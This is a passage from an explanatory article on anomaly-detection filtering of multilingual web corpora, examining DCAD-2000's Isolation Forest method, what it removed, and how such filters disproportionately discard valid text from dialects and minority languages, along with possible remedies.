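| Perplexity | Text that is not fluent | A language model for the language |

Shen and colleagues then subtract each statistic's mean and divide by its standard deviation. They pass the eight results to an Isolation Forest, which gives a document a higher anomaly score the fewer random cuts it takes to isolate it.

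Standardising makes no difference to an Isolation Forest if the same mean and standard deviation are used for every document. The forest cuts a statistic at a random point between its smallest and largest values, and rescaling moves the cut along with the values, so it separates the same documents. Standardising does matter for detectors that measure distance, because a word count in the thousands would otherwise outweigh a ratio between 0 and 1.

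The method therefore adapts to a language only if each language has its own forest, or at least its own mean and standard deviation. Shen and colleagues do not state outright that this is the case. Their formula takes the mean "across the dataset", but their scatter plots show the detector's output for a Chinese corpus alone. The proportions removed also suggest separate forests, because a single forest for all languages would probably delete most of a language whose pages are unusually long or short, yet most of the larger languages lose between 5% and 16%.

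A separate forest for each language takes little compute to train because a forest's size doesn't depend on the size of the corpus. By default, scikit-learn, the Python library that Shen and colleagues used, builds 100 trees from 256 documents each. A forest for English would therefore learn from at most 25,600 of the 1.4 billion English documents.

Shen and colleagues also kept the library's default cut-off, which for Isolation Forest is a score of 0.5. A document is removed if it takes fewer than about 10.2 cuts on average to isolate. The same threshold applies to every language, so nobody has to choose one for each language. It isn't based on an estimate of how much of a language's text is bad, and even a clean corpus will usually lose some documents.

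### Perplexity, and languages without a model

Perplexity is an anomaly score in its own right, and developers often filter web text by perplexity alone. It measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of words and $p$ is the probability the model assigns to each word given the words before it. If a four-word message has probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, its perplexity is 10. Replacing the last word with a rare one that has a probability of 0.0005 raises the perplexity to about 32. In a 400-word document, the same change would raise it by only about 1%, so perplexity is much less reliable for short texts.

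A perplexity filter resembles a detector fitted on a reference set, because the text that trained the language model defines what is normal. For DCAD-2000 that text is Wikipedia, so chat, poetry and transcribed speech will tend to have high perplexity even when they are good. The Isolation Forest instead treats the bulk of the corpus itself as normal, and DCAD-2000 combines the two definitions.

An ordinary perplexity filter removes only documents above a threshold, whereas the forest can also flag documents with unusually low perplexity. This helps catch repetitive boilerplate, which is easy to predict, but it could also flag exceptionally clean prose.

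Shen and colleagues trained a perplexity model only for languages with at least 10,000 good Wikipedia sentences, and assigned a perplexity of 500 to every document in any other language. Because perplexity is constant within each of those other languages, the forest can't use it to separate documents in the same language and has only seven useful statistics.

Detectors may have even fewer informative features in the smallest languages. The Hugging Face page for OpenBMB's *DCAD-2000* (2025) shows a sample record in Ghotuo, a Nigerian language. The text is a 16-word fragment of a picture dictionary. Its perplexity is 500, and its ratios for repeated characters, repeated words, stopwords and flagged words are all zero. Only its length, its special characters and the language identifier's confidence could distinguish it from other documents. If Ghotuo has no stopword list, the stopword ratio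 is zero for every document in the language.

Shen and colleagues left out one statistic at a time and found the language identifier's confidence particularly important. They also acknowledge that the identifier has known limitations when it covers so many languages. The filter therefore relies heavily on a score that is likely to be least reliable in the languages where the filter has the fewest other statistics to use.

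### What the filter removed

The filter removed 7.69% of the documents, or roughly 720 million. The share of disk space was much larger, at about a fifth. These figures come from the counts that Shen and colleagues publish for each language and script:

| Label in the corpus | Documents removed | Share of documents | Share of disk space |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 101 million | 7% | 21% |
| Chinese | 71 million | 9% | 36% |
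| French | 40 million | 7% | 19% |
| Swahili | 1.8 million | 15% | 23% |
| Telugu | 0.8 million | 7% | 16% |
| Linear A | 0.3 million | 17% | 36% |

Removed English documents are on average 3.4 times as large as kept ones, so the filter seems to remove mainly long pages. That would make sense, because word counts have a long upper tail and random cuts quickly isolate the most extreme values. Some of these pages must be long lists of products or keywords, but novels and legal codes are also unusually long.

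The published token counts don't show this difference. Removed and kept English documents both average about 920 tokens, and the two averages are also nearly equal in Russian and French. The token counts were probably estimated from the number of documents, so the disk sizes are more reliable.

The number of Serbo-Croatian documents removed from MaLA, 8 million, is not evidence of noise, although Shen and colleagues cite the removal as a sign that the corpus needed rigorous cleaning.

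#### Documents in scripts that nobody uses

The last row of the table shows the clearest sign of failure. Nobody has deciphered Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, yet the corpus had 1.64 million documents under that label, and the filter kept 1.37 million of them. It also kept 3.9 million documents in cuneiform and 1.1 million in Egyptian hieroglyphs. These documents are almost certainly pages of stray symbols or corrupted text that the language identifier assigned to the wrong script.

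This is masking on a large scale, since nearly everything under such a label is junk. Shen and colleagues call a language with between 1 million and 100 million documents "medium-resource", which includes Linear A. At least a dozen of their 142 medium-resource languages appear to be labels of this kind, where the identifier recognised a script but no language.

A developer could have caught these cases without a detector by reading ten documents under each label or dropping scripts that no living community uses.

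#### The audit

Shen and colleagues also checked the filter by hand in English, Chinese, German, Japanese and French. In each language, a proficient annotator rated 100 kept and 100 removed documents as good, borderline or bad. About 4.4% of the kept documents were noise, and about 5.2% of the removed ones were good.

Taken at face value, these results are excellent. Out of every 1,000 documents, the filter would remove 77, about 73 of them bad, and keep 923, about 41 of them bad. Precision would be 95% and recall about 64%. Even so, if 5.2% of 720 million removed documents were good, the filter would discard about 37 million good documents.

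However, all five languages are among the 13 largest in the corpus, and each has a good perplexity model and word lists. The audit therefore doesn't show how the filter performs in the roughly 2,000 smallest languages. The paper's main text also doesn't mention whether the annotators knew which documents the filter had removed, and knowing this could have influenced their ratings.

### Effect on trained models

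To find out whether the cleaning helps, Shen and colleagues further trained three existing language models on text in nine languages. The models were a 1-billion-parameter Llama, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen and a 32-billion-parameter Aya. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then tested the models on FineTask, a set of reading, reasoning and text generation tasks.

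The table shows the scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) after training on the text without the anomaly filter and then with it.

| Language | Llama, 1 billion | Qwen, 7 billion | Aya, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.11 → 0.35 | 0.74 → 0.80 | 0.74 → 0.79 |
| Chinese | 0.12 → 0.32 | 0.75 → 0.82 | 0.69 → 0.75 |
| Swahili | 0.08 → 0.29 | 0.25 → 0.34 | 0.35 → 0.44 |
| Thai | 0.14 → 0.21 | 0.57 → 0.64 | 0.38 → 0.46 |
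| Telugu | 0.02 → 0.06 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.15 → 0.25 |

The filter improved all 27 combinations of model and language. Shen and colleagues also compared it with fixed thresholds like those used to build ROOTS, an earlier multilingual corpus. They report that the thresholds gave modest improvements and that the anomaly filter beat them by 3% to 10%.

The gains for the smallest model are surprisingly large. Removing about one French document in fourteen supposedly tripled its score, whereas the filters in the Russian experiments by Shevchenko and Bruches changed scores by a few hundredths at most. Another chart in the paper with the French results plots a French baseline for the same Llama model on an axis that starts at 0.26, so the baseline score of 0.11 would not fit. The two baselines seem to be different things, and the paper doesn't explain how they differ. The gains of 4 to 10 points for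 the two larger models are easier to believe.

The paper's main text reports no random-removal control. Training every model on the same number of tokens can replace that control if the corpus is large enough. The charts for French, Chinese and Turkish go up to 30 billion tokens, and the corpora for those languages are easily large enough. Telugu has only 3.9 billion tokens after cleaning, so a run of that length would repeat the whole corpus nearly eight times. The tests for small languages would therefore benefit from a random-removal control.

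#### Four detectors

Shen and colleagues also cleaned the text with a one-class SVM, LOF and K-means, a method that groups documents into clusters and flags those far from the centre of their cluster. These are the average scores over the nine languages:

| Model | No filter | Isolation Forest | One-class SVM | LOF | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
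| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Aya, 32 billion | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Isolation Forest scored highest in 20 of the 27 combinations and tied for first in one, so it seems to suit surface statistics.

The comparison may reflect how much each detector removed as well as how well it ranked the documents. By default, scikit-learn's one-class SVM flags about half of the training documents as outliers, and its K-means flags none. If Shen and colleagues kept the defaults throughout, the SVM would have deleted several times as much text as the forest. They list only the models' scores, so we don't know how much each detector removed. A fairer test would have every detector remove the same share, such as the 8% of documents it scores as most anomalous.

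*MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann et al., 2026) compared detectors on thousands of numerical tables, the same form as DCAD-2000's eight statistics. Isolation Forest ranked behind nearest neighbours and LOF, and about level with the one-class SVM. Its advantages for web text are mostly that it is fast and has little to tune, so a developer working on a small language, with enough compute for a slower detector, might well rank documents better with nearest neighbours.

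#### Comparison with other corpora

Shen and colleagues also trained the three models separately on FineWeb2, their new Common Crawl text and the full DCAD-2000, then compared the results on three benchmarks that cover many more languages. DCAD-2000 gave the best result every time. For the smallest languages, Aya's accuracy at sorting texts by topic was 17% after training on FineWeb2 and 26% after training on DCAD-2000.

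This comparison is weak evidence about the filter, because DCAD-2000 contains FineWeb2 plus much other text. Some of the scores are also too low to interpret. Random guessing would get about 14% on SIB-200, a topic test with seven possible answers, but the small Llama model scored between 4% and 10% in every group of languages.

Shen and colleagues conclude that the gains are modest for large languages and substantial for small ones. That is true of Aya on the topic test, but the reverse is true on Glot500-c, which measures how well a model predicts text. There, Aya's error fell by 49 points in the largest languages and by 10 in the smallest. The biggest gain the paper attributes to small languages (53 points) was in the largest ones.

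### Anomaly scores or thresholds for each language

FineWeb2 solves the same problem by adapting its rules to each language. It sets a separate threshold for each statistic, whereas DCAD-2000 combines the statistics into one score. A combined score can catch a page that is slightly odd in several ways. Separate thresholds let a developer see which rule removed a page and decide that only high values of a statistic count as bad.

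Penedo and colleagues designed FineWeb2's pipeline to adapt automatically, so a new language needs only its own statistics. Shen and colleagues describe tuning its thresholds for more than 1,000 languages as slow and resource-intensive, but the resource-intensive part was training 207 models to choose the rules, which is finished.

Most of the text in DCAD-2000 had already been through the threshold filters in the FineWeb or FineWeb2 pipeline before anomaly detection, so the dataset can't be used to compare the two approaches. FineWeb, FineWeb2 and new Common Crawl text that Shen and colleagues processed with the FineWeb2 code make up 89% of the documents.

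Researchers could compare the two filters directly, because Penedo and colleagues released their corpus after removing duplicates but before applying the later filters, along with the code for the pipeline, training and evaluation. They could apply both filters to that text in a few languages, adjust them to remove the same share, and add a control that removes text at random. Including several languages without a perplexity model would show whether the anomaly detector still helps where it has the least information.

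## When the filter removes valid text from minorities

The filter in the invented bank corpus removed 60% of the rare valid messages and 1.6% of the ordinary ones. Partly for arithmetic reasons, a detector can delete one group's messages far more often than another's even if it has no information about who wrote them and neither it nor its builder is prejudiced.

### Why a small group gets high scores

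The argument has four steps:

1. An anomaly detector gives high scores to documents that are unlike most of the corpus.
2. The largest group of writers supplies most of the corpus, so its vocabulary, spelling and subjects determine what counts as typical.
3. A small group that writes differently is far from typical even when its text is correct.
4. A single cut-off for everybody therefore removes a larger share of the small group's valid text.

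Distance to the mean shows how much group size matters. Suppose the average message of the large group and the average message of the small group are $\delta$ apart, and the small group makes up a share $g$ of the corpus. The overall mean lies on the line between the two averages, at these distances:

$$\text{from the small group: }(1-g)\,\delta\qquad\text{from the large group: }g\,\delta$$

If $\delta$ is 10 and the small group is 3% of the corpus, the small group's average message scores 9.7 and the large group's scores 0.3. If the groups wrote the same messages but were equal in size, both would score 5.

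Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2021), in *FAIROD*, argue that because detectors look for statistical minorities, and social minorities are statistical minorities by definition, a detector will flag a minority group's members too often whenever group membership is unrelated to the fault it is meant to find. In their simulation, the minority's anomaly scores and flag rate both rose as the difference in group size grew. P and Abraham (2020), in *Fair Outlier Detection*, had already warned that the mainstream a detector learns may coincide with the majority. Both papers discuss detectors that single people out for police stops or fraud checks, but the same reasoning applies to filters that delete documents.

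Hiding the group label from the detector doesn't solve the problem, because other features reveal the group. Shekhar and colleagues point out that each such feature gives the detector another way to score the minority as unusual. Dialect changes spelling, vocabulary and grammar at once, so it can affect a message's word counts, its perplexity and the confidence of a language identifier.

They also describe a feedback loop in which a classifier trained on the flagged items as labelled examples learns the detector's bias and may amplify it. A developer who trains a lightweight quality filter on the pages that an anomaly detector removed would run this risk.

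### When small groups pass and large ones don't

The third step of the argument assumes that the detector compares each document with the whole corpus. A neighbour-based detector compares each document only with its nearest neighbours, so a small group can pass the filter if its members are close together.

Suppose a detector scores each message by the distance to its second-nearest neighbour. A bank's ordinary messages are 0.1 apart on a line, and ten messages in Scots are a long way off. If the Scots messages are also 0.1 apart, nearly every message in both groups scores 0.1, and the detector keeps the Scots ones. If the Scots messages are 1 apart, they score ten times as high as the ordinary ones. The local outlier factor (LOF) gives the Scots messages a value close to 1 in both cases, because it compares the density around a message with the density around its neighbours.

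As in the example of eleven points, a remote group passes the filter only if it has more than $k$ members, so with $k=10$ all ten Scots messages would score high. If the detector scores by distance to the mean, a remote group scores high even when its members are close together.

P and Abraham describe how LOF can flag members of a minority too often or too rarely. In their example, a dataset is 75% men and 25% women, and the distance measure treats people of the same sex as more alike. An unusual man has mostly men around him, so his neighbourhood is compact. An equally unusual woman has a mixed neighbourhood, which is looser, so she gets a higher score. But a distance measure can also place members of a minority very close together, and LOF then fails to flag them.

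#### Four detectors on simulated groups

Ding and colleagues tested these effects on simulated data, where they knew which items were real anomalies. They generated two groups, A and B, of 1,000 items each, with real anomalies making up 5% or 10% of each group. Of each item's 15 features, five differed between the groups, five showed whether the item was an anomaly, and five were irrelevant.

Shekhar and colleagues then changed one thing about group B at a time and ran four detectors: LOF, Isolation Forest, an ordinary autoencoder, and FairOD, their own autoencoder trained to flag both groups at equal rates. Each detector flagged as many items as there were real anomalies.

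| Change to group B | LOF | Isolation Forest | Autoencoder | FairOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 80% of its members dropped | Flags too few of B and more valid items in A | Flags far too many of B | Flags too many of B | Little difference between groups |
| Up to 80% of its real anomalies dropped | Lower precision for B | Lower precision for B | Lower precision for B | Lower precision for B |
| Noisier measurements, with scattered anomalies | Flags too many valid items in B | Flags too many valid items in B | Flags too many valid items in B | Flags too many valid items in B |
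| Some members take on features of A, which splits B into fragments | Flags almost nothing but B | Flags slightly too many valid items in B | Flags too many valid items in B | Flags too many valid items in B |

Isolation Forest did worst when group B was small. Randomly removing members of a group leaves the rest further apart, and Ding and colleagues prove that a random cut is more likely to fall between members of a sparser group. In the bank's corpus, about eight of the 256 messages in each tree's subsample would come from the 300 rare valid messages, and a request that appears in only three messages would be missing from more than 90% of trees.

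LOF's leniency towards the small group also has a drawback, because masking made group B's real anomalies harder to find once there were fewer valid items around them. A filter based on LOF could therefore keep a small group's junk as well as its good text.

LOF did worst of the four detectors when group B broke into fragments, and beyond a certain point it flagged no one in group A. This could matter a lot for text, because writers of a dialect with no standard spelling may each spell it differently, so their messages could form many tiny clusters instead of one large one. A bank that chose LOF to protect a compact minority would then be using the worst detector for a fragmented one.

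In the experiments with noise and fragments, group B lost more valid text even though the groups were equal in size. So a filter can harm a group that isn't rare if its documents are further apart than another group's. Noise did little damage when the real anomalies formed a tight cluster, because they stayed easy to tell apart from noisy but valid items.

Ding and colleagues used the true answers to choose the best settings for each dataset. This gave the detectors one advantage, because someone cleaning a corpus doesn't have those answers. On the other hand, 15 well-separated features are a rough substitute for text.

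#### A majority that an Isolation Forest flagged

*Comparative Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Mixed Code-Text Corpora* (Wang, 2026) gives an example from real text in which the larger group fared worse. The corpus contained 10,000 short samples from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask questions. About 52% were ordinary language and 48% code. Wang represented each sample by TF-IDF weights for 500 terms and set each detector to flag the 5% of samples it ranked most anomalous.

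| Detector | Natural language flagged | Code flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 496 of 5,201 (9.54%) | 4 of 4,799 (0.08%) |
| Autoencoder | 349 of 5,201 (6.71%) | 151 of 4,799 (3.15%) |

The two kinds of sample were about equally common, so rarity can't explain this. Wang attributes it to questions varying widely in vocabulary and structure, while code follows strict patterns and so forms a denser region. The Isolation Forest mainly flagged long, detailed technical questions with rare terms, which are probably among the more useful posts on the site.

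Nobody checked whether the flagged samples were faulty, so the study measures imbalance, not error. Wang regards the 15 samples that both detectors flagged as high-confidence outliers, but two lists of 500 drawn at random from 10,000 would share about 25, so the overlap is weak evidence that those samples are outliers.

### What filters have done to dialects and minority languages

Wang's study is the only one here that ran anomaly detectors on real text, and its groups were not made up of people. The evidence about groups of people comes from other filters, chiefly word lists, classifiers and fixed rules. That evidence is relevant because anomaly detectors often use the same signals. For example, DCAD-2000 gives its Isolation Forest a language identifier's confidence and a perplexity score, so any bias in those numbers enters the anomaly score.

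In the best-known early case, the web corpus C4 left out every page containing a word from a list of obscene or offensive terms. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, found that this removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

#### African American Language

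*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 newer filters on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many African Americans use. The filters included language identifiers, toxicity classifiers, classifiers that look for text resembling Wikipedia or books, large language models that rate quality, and a perplexity model trained on Wikipedia. The last of these is the closest to an anomaly detector.

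A dialect classifier identified 235,490 texts in African American Language in a large web corpus, and Deas and colleagues drew an equal number in the English typical of White Americans. Of the 16 filters they tested, 13 favoured the second set.

This result compares average scores and doesn't count removals, so a filter could favour one group and still remove few documents from either. The texts in African American Language were also shorter, averaging 510 words or tokens against 785, and *AboutMe*, a 2024 study of web filters, found that nearly every model-based filter it tested gives longer pages higher scores. Length may therefore explain some of the gap.

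The dialect classifier is the filter test's biggest weakness. Its developers trained it on tweets, and it is much less reliable on web pages. Deas and colleagues had three native speakers of African American Language read texts that the classifier had picked out of C4. The speakers found features of the dialect in only 31% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability of 0.8 to 0.9, and in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms or artists' names. The filter test used a threshold of 0.8, so much of the supposed dialect text may have been keyword spam, which a good filter should remove.

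For example, if 30% of the texts labelled African American Language are genuine and the rest are spam, a filter that removes 10% of the genuine texts and half of the spam would appear to remove 38% of African American Language. Dodge and colleagues used the same dialect classifier, so their figures have the same problem.

Deas and colleagues also ran the filters on texts known to be in the dialect: transcribed conversations, tweets and hip hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters favoured the conversations over the other two sources. Using the conversations avoids the classifier's errors, but the researchers didn't compare these texts with mainstream English from similar sources, so the test doesn't settle whether the filters are biased against the dialect itself.

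#### What website owners wrote about themselves

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) avoided the dialect classifier by using pages where website owners introduce themselves. They collected these pages from 10.3 million sites, extracted details such as country and occupation, and ran ten filters on another page from each site. The filters were classifiers, language identifiers, a perplexity model and a set of fixed rules.

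One language identifier was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Part of the difference came from subject matter, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites belonged to a topic full of product specifications. But every language identifier still gave pages associated with Asia the lowest scores after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic. Some pages mixed English with another language, and the identifiers also mistook names of people, products and places for foreign text.

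Lucy and colleagues predicted that filters would favour the polished text of organisations over the informal writing of individuals, but every filter favoured individuals overall. The fixed rules removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages. Informality alone therefore doesn't always make a page more likely to be removed.

### When much of the flagged text really is junk

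Text labelled as a minority language is often junk, so a high removal rate may be correct. The speakers in Deas and colleagues' study judged that 51% of the C4 texts with features of African American Language were unlikely to come from a native speaker, and most of those did not seem to be written by a person. Some of the rest came from companies imitating the dialect in their advertising.

A filter can be right about most of what it removes and still discard most of a language's good text, as happened with the French-based Creoles. In *KréyoLID*, Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2025) searched the pages that FineWeb2's threshold filters had discarded. They counted a page as likely Creole if it contained at least five different words from a list of words distinctive of the language, and applied the same test to the pages that FineWeb2 had kept.

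In this table, the percentages come from dividing their counts:

| Creole | Pages discarded | Discarded pages that passed the word test | Kept pages that passed | Share of passing pages that FineWeb2 had discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesser Antillean | 109,000 | 7,400 (7%) | 900 | 89% |
| Guadeloupean | 10,900 | 3,000 (28%) | 2,800 | 52% |
| French Guianese | 5,600 | 1,800 (32%) | 900 | 67% |
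| Haitian | 4,467,000 | 351,000 (8%) | 223,000 | 61% |
| Seychellois | 234,000 | 2,500 (1%) | 3,100 | 45% |
| Mauritian | 807,000 | 6,900 (1%) | 7,800 | 47% |
| Réunionese | 7,800 | 3,500 (45%) | 7,400 | 32% |

Adding the rescued pages raises the Lesser Antillean corpus from 900 pages to 8,300, about nine times as many. (Dent and colleagues write that the rescued pages alone outnumber the kept ones by more than nine to one, but their table gives a ratio of about eight.)

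The third and fifth columns measure different things. For Lesser Antillean Creole, 93% of the discarded pages failed the word test, which supports the filter. But the filter also discarded 89% of the pages that passed the test, a figure that approximates the false removal rate. Both figures can be true because junk vastly outnumbers good text under that label, so quoting only the first would make the filter look excellent.

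The word test shows that a page is probably in the language or a close relative, but it doesn't measure quality, so a repetitive or badly formatted page can pass. Dent and colleagues looked through the rescued pages and found a small portion of errors, such as texts in Hiligaynon, a language of the Philippines. Most of the rest were in the right language, or at least in the right group of Creoles, and included song lyrics, religious texts and parliamentary reports. The test also misses good text. On a set of Wikipedia articles, it found 79% of those in French Guianese Creole.

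FineWeb2 also kept low-quality text. About 62% of the Mauritian pages it kept failed the test, which Dent and colleagues attribute to repetitive text, especially from commercial websites. Its filters were therefore both too strict and too lenient on Mauritian, so no single change to a cut-off can fix both errors.

### What the removal costs the trained model

Larson and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of what a model loses when its training data lacks unusual but valid phrasings. Their experiment used three ways of collecting messages for ten kinds of banking request. In all three, paid participants paraphrased example sentences over three rounds.

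- The "same" method showed the volunteers the same examples every time.
- The "random" method used randomly chosen paraphrases from the previous round as the next examples.
- The "unique" method ran an anomaly detector, had other workers discard the errors among the top 10%, and used the valid outliers as the next examples.

Each method gave between 5,600 and 6,000 messages. Larson and colleagues set aside 15% of each set for testing and trained two classifiers on the rest, a support vector machine and fastText, a small neural network. This is their accuracy:

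| Training messages | SVM, tested on "same" | SVM, tested on "unique" | fastText, tested on "same" | fastText, tested on "unique" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Random | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Unique | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A classifier trained without the unusual phrasings gets about one in five of the "unique" test messages wrong. But it does as well as the others on the ordinary test, so a developer who used only that test would see no problem. Including the unusual phrasings did not lower accuracy on the ordinary messages.

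The loss on the new phrasings alone was probably larger than it appears in the table. About a third of the "unique" set came from the first round of collection, which all three methods shared. If the SVM got 99% of that third right, it must have averaged only about 72% on the rest to reach 81% overall.

This experiment tests filtering only indirectly, because the "same" method never collected the unusual phrasings. A filter that removed all of them would leave similar data, but a real filter would remove only some. The harm from losing them also depends on the task. When Larson and colleagues trained a model to pick out the amount, currency and date in questions about exchange rates, its F1 score on the "unique" test was 93.1 without the unusual phrasings and 94.9 with them.

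Lucy and colleagues add that removal isn't always a loss to the writers, since some people would rather keep their pages out of a language model's training data. But that is a reason to ask writers what they want, which an anomaly score doesn't measure.

### Remedies and their costs

#### Measuring each group separately

The easiest step is to report the false removal rate for each group, as the bank did when it found the 60% figure. For a web corpus, that means auditing each language label separately.

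A sample of 100 discarded pages would have been enough to reveal the problem for Lesser Antillean Creole. It would contain about seven good pages, which puts the share of good pages among the discards between about 3% and 14%, and the false removal rate between 80% and 94%. For Seychellois Creole, the filter discarded almost half of the pages that passed the word test, but a sample of 100 discards could easily contain none of them, because they made up only one discarded page in a hundred.

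Most of the effort goes into identifying the groups. Web corpora come with language labels, but dialect labels require a classifier, and the one in Deas and colleagues' study was wrong more often than right on C4. If the bank knows from its records which customers write in Scots, it doesn't need the classifier.

#### A cut-off for each group

The bank could rank each group's messages separately and remove the same share from each. P and Abraham describe this as a quota system and consider it simple and effective for a single characteristic with a few possible values. Suppose 200 of the bank's 10,000 messages are in Scots, and a single cut-off for all messages would remove 100 of them. Removing the most anomalous 5% of each group would instead remove 10 Scots messages and 490 others.

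Equal removal rates are fair only if the groups contain similar shares of faulty text. If a broken form had garbled 120 of the 200 Scots messages, the quota would leave at least 110 garbled ones in the corpus. Shekhar and colleagues also object that a detector can satisfy equal rates by flagging documents at random. They therefore also want it to rank the documents within each group much as an ordinary detector would, and they assume that the ordinary detector's ranking is reliable.

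Quotas also stop working when there are many groups. Combining 77 kinds of request, five varieties of English and three ways of contacting the bank would give 1,155 groups. Each would have fewer than nine messages on average, and 5% of nine is less than one.

P and Abraham propose FairLOF for such cases. It shortens or lengthens the distances that LOF uses, depending on how many of a person's neighbours come from other groups. On four datasets about people, FairLOF reduced one measure of imbalance between groups by about 30% on average, but another by only 12%, when its list of outliers largely matched LOF's (overlap of about 0.9, where 1 means identical lists). These datasets had no verified outliers, so the tests measure how closely FairLOF agrees with LOF, not whether its choices are correct.

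A reference set for each group can limit the damage more directly. With the p-values of Bates and colleagues, the bank could cap the chance of removing a valid Scots message at 5% if it has at least 19 good Scots messages that it didn't use to fit the detector. With exactly 19, the bank would remove a new message only if that message scored higher than all of them. This method requires no assumption about how much faulty text each group contains, but it won't find many faults in a group whose valid messages vary widely.

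#### Having speakers read the flagged text

A Scots speaker can tell a Scots message from a garbled one. Deas and colleagues measured how much three native speakers of African American Language agreed in their judgements of texts, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.75 on whether a text had features of African American Language and 0.62 on whether a native speaker had probably written it. It was 0.19 on whether a language model should ever produce such a text, and about zero on whether the text reinforced stereotypes.

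Speakers can say fairly reliably what a text is, but they disagree about whether it belongs in a corpus. A developer would therefore need several readers and a rule for settling disagreements, and shouldn't treat one speaker's view as the community's.

Hiring speakers to judge text is expensive at web scale, and a developer may not find any for the smallest languages. Deas and colleagues paid $22.50 an hour for judgements on 1,054 texts. A developer can get the most from the budget by spending it on the groups with the highest removal rates.

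#### Giving flagged text less weight

A developer can give a flagged document less weight in training instead of deleting it. If the bank gives the 500 flagged messages a fifth of the usual weight, together they count as much as 100 ordinary messages.

| Kind of message | Nothing removed | Flagged messages at one-fifth weight | Flagged messages deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and valid | 300 | 156 | 120 |
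| Faulty | 300 | 164 | 130 |

The figures are totals of the weights, so a message at one-fifth weight counts as 0.2. Lower weights give the bank back the equivalent of 36 rare valid messages but also let in the equivalent of 34 faulty ones, so the average benefit is small. The benefit is larger for the smallest groups. If the filter flagged all three credit-score messages, lower weights would leave the model three weak examples instead of none.

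Some web-scale developers do something similar by sampling. Lucy and colleagues note that the makers of GPT-3 kept pages at random, with a probability that depended on a quality score, instead of applying a fixed cut-off. Sampling works for a large group but is riskier for a tiny one. If each of the three credit-score messages had a 20% chance of staying, there would be a 51% chance of losing all three.

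#### Telling rare text from mislabelled text

Larson and colleagues' workers made this distinction by comparing each flagged message with the most similar message from another class and judging whether it was closer in meaning to its own class or the other one. "What is the correct ABA?" would pass when compared with a message about branch opening times, but "I've lost my card", labelled as a failed transfer, would fail when compared with a near-identical message in the lost-card class. A person still has to make each judgement, but this is quicker than checking a message against all 77 classes.

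Second-split forgetting tries to automate the distinction. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*:

1. Divide the labelled documents at random into two halves.
2. Train a classifier on one half until it has learned those labels, including the wrong ones.
3. Continue training the same classifier on the other half only.
4. For each document in the original half, record when the classifier stops predicting its recorded label.

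The classifier tends to forget mislabelled documents quickly when it trains on the other half of the bank's corpus. That half has plenty of correctly labelled lost-card messages, and each one pushes the classifier away from filing "I've lost my card" under failed transfer. The classifier tends to remember rare valid documents for longer, because little in the other half contradicts them. Maini and colleagues found this pattern on several datasets. They also found that measures based only on the initial training struggled to separate mislabelled documents from rare valid ones.

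The bank would have to repeat the procedure with the halves swapped to cover every message. The classifier must also be large enough to memorise wrong labels. Off-topic messages, such as football jokes, would probably look rare rather than mislabelled, because nothing in the other half contradicts them.

The method also needs labels, which web pages don't have. For those, a developer can search the discarded pages as Dent and colleagues did. Their word test took about half a second for 10,000 Wikipedia articles, over 200 times faster than a standard language identifier, and nine parallel jobs processed 2.6 billion web pages in a few hours. The test works well for languages with distinctive spelling but poorly for Nigerian Pidgin, because most of its common words are also English words. For Pidgin, Dent and colleagues suggest searching for short phrases such as "no dey" instead.
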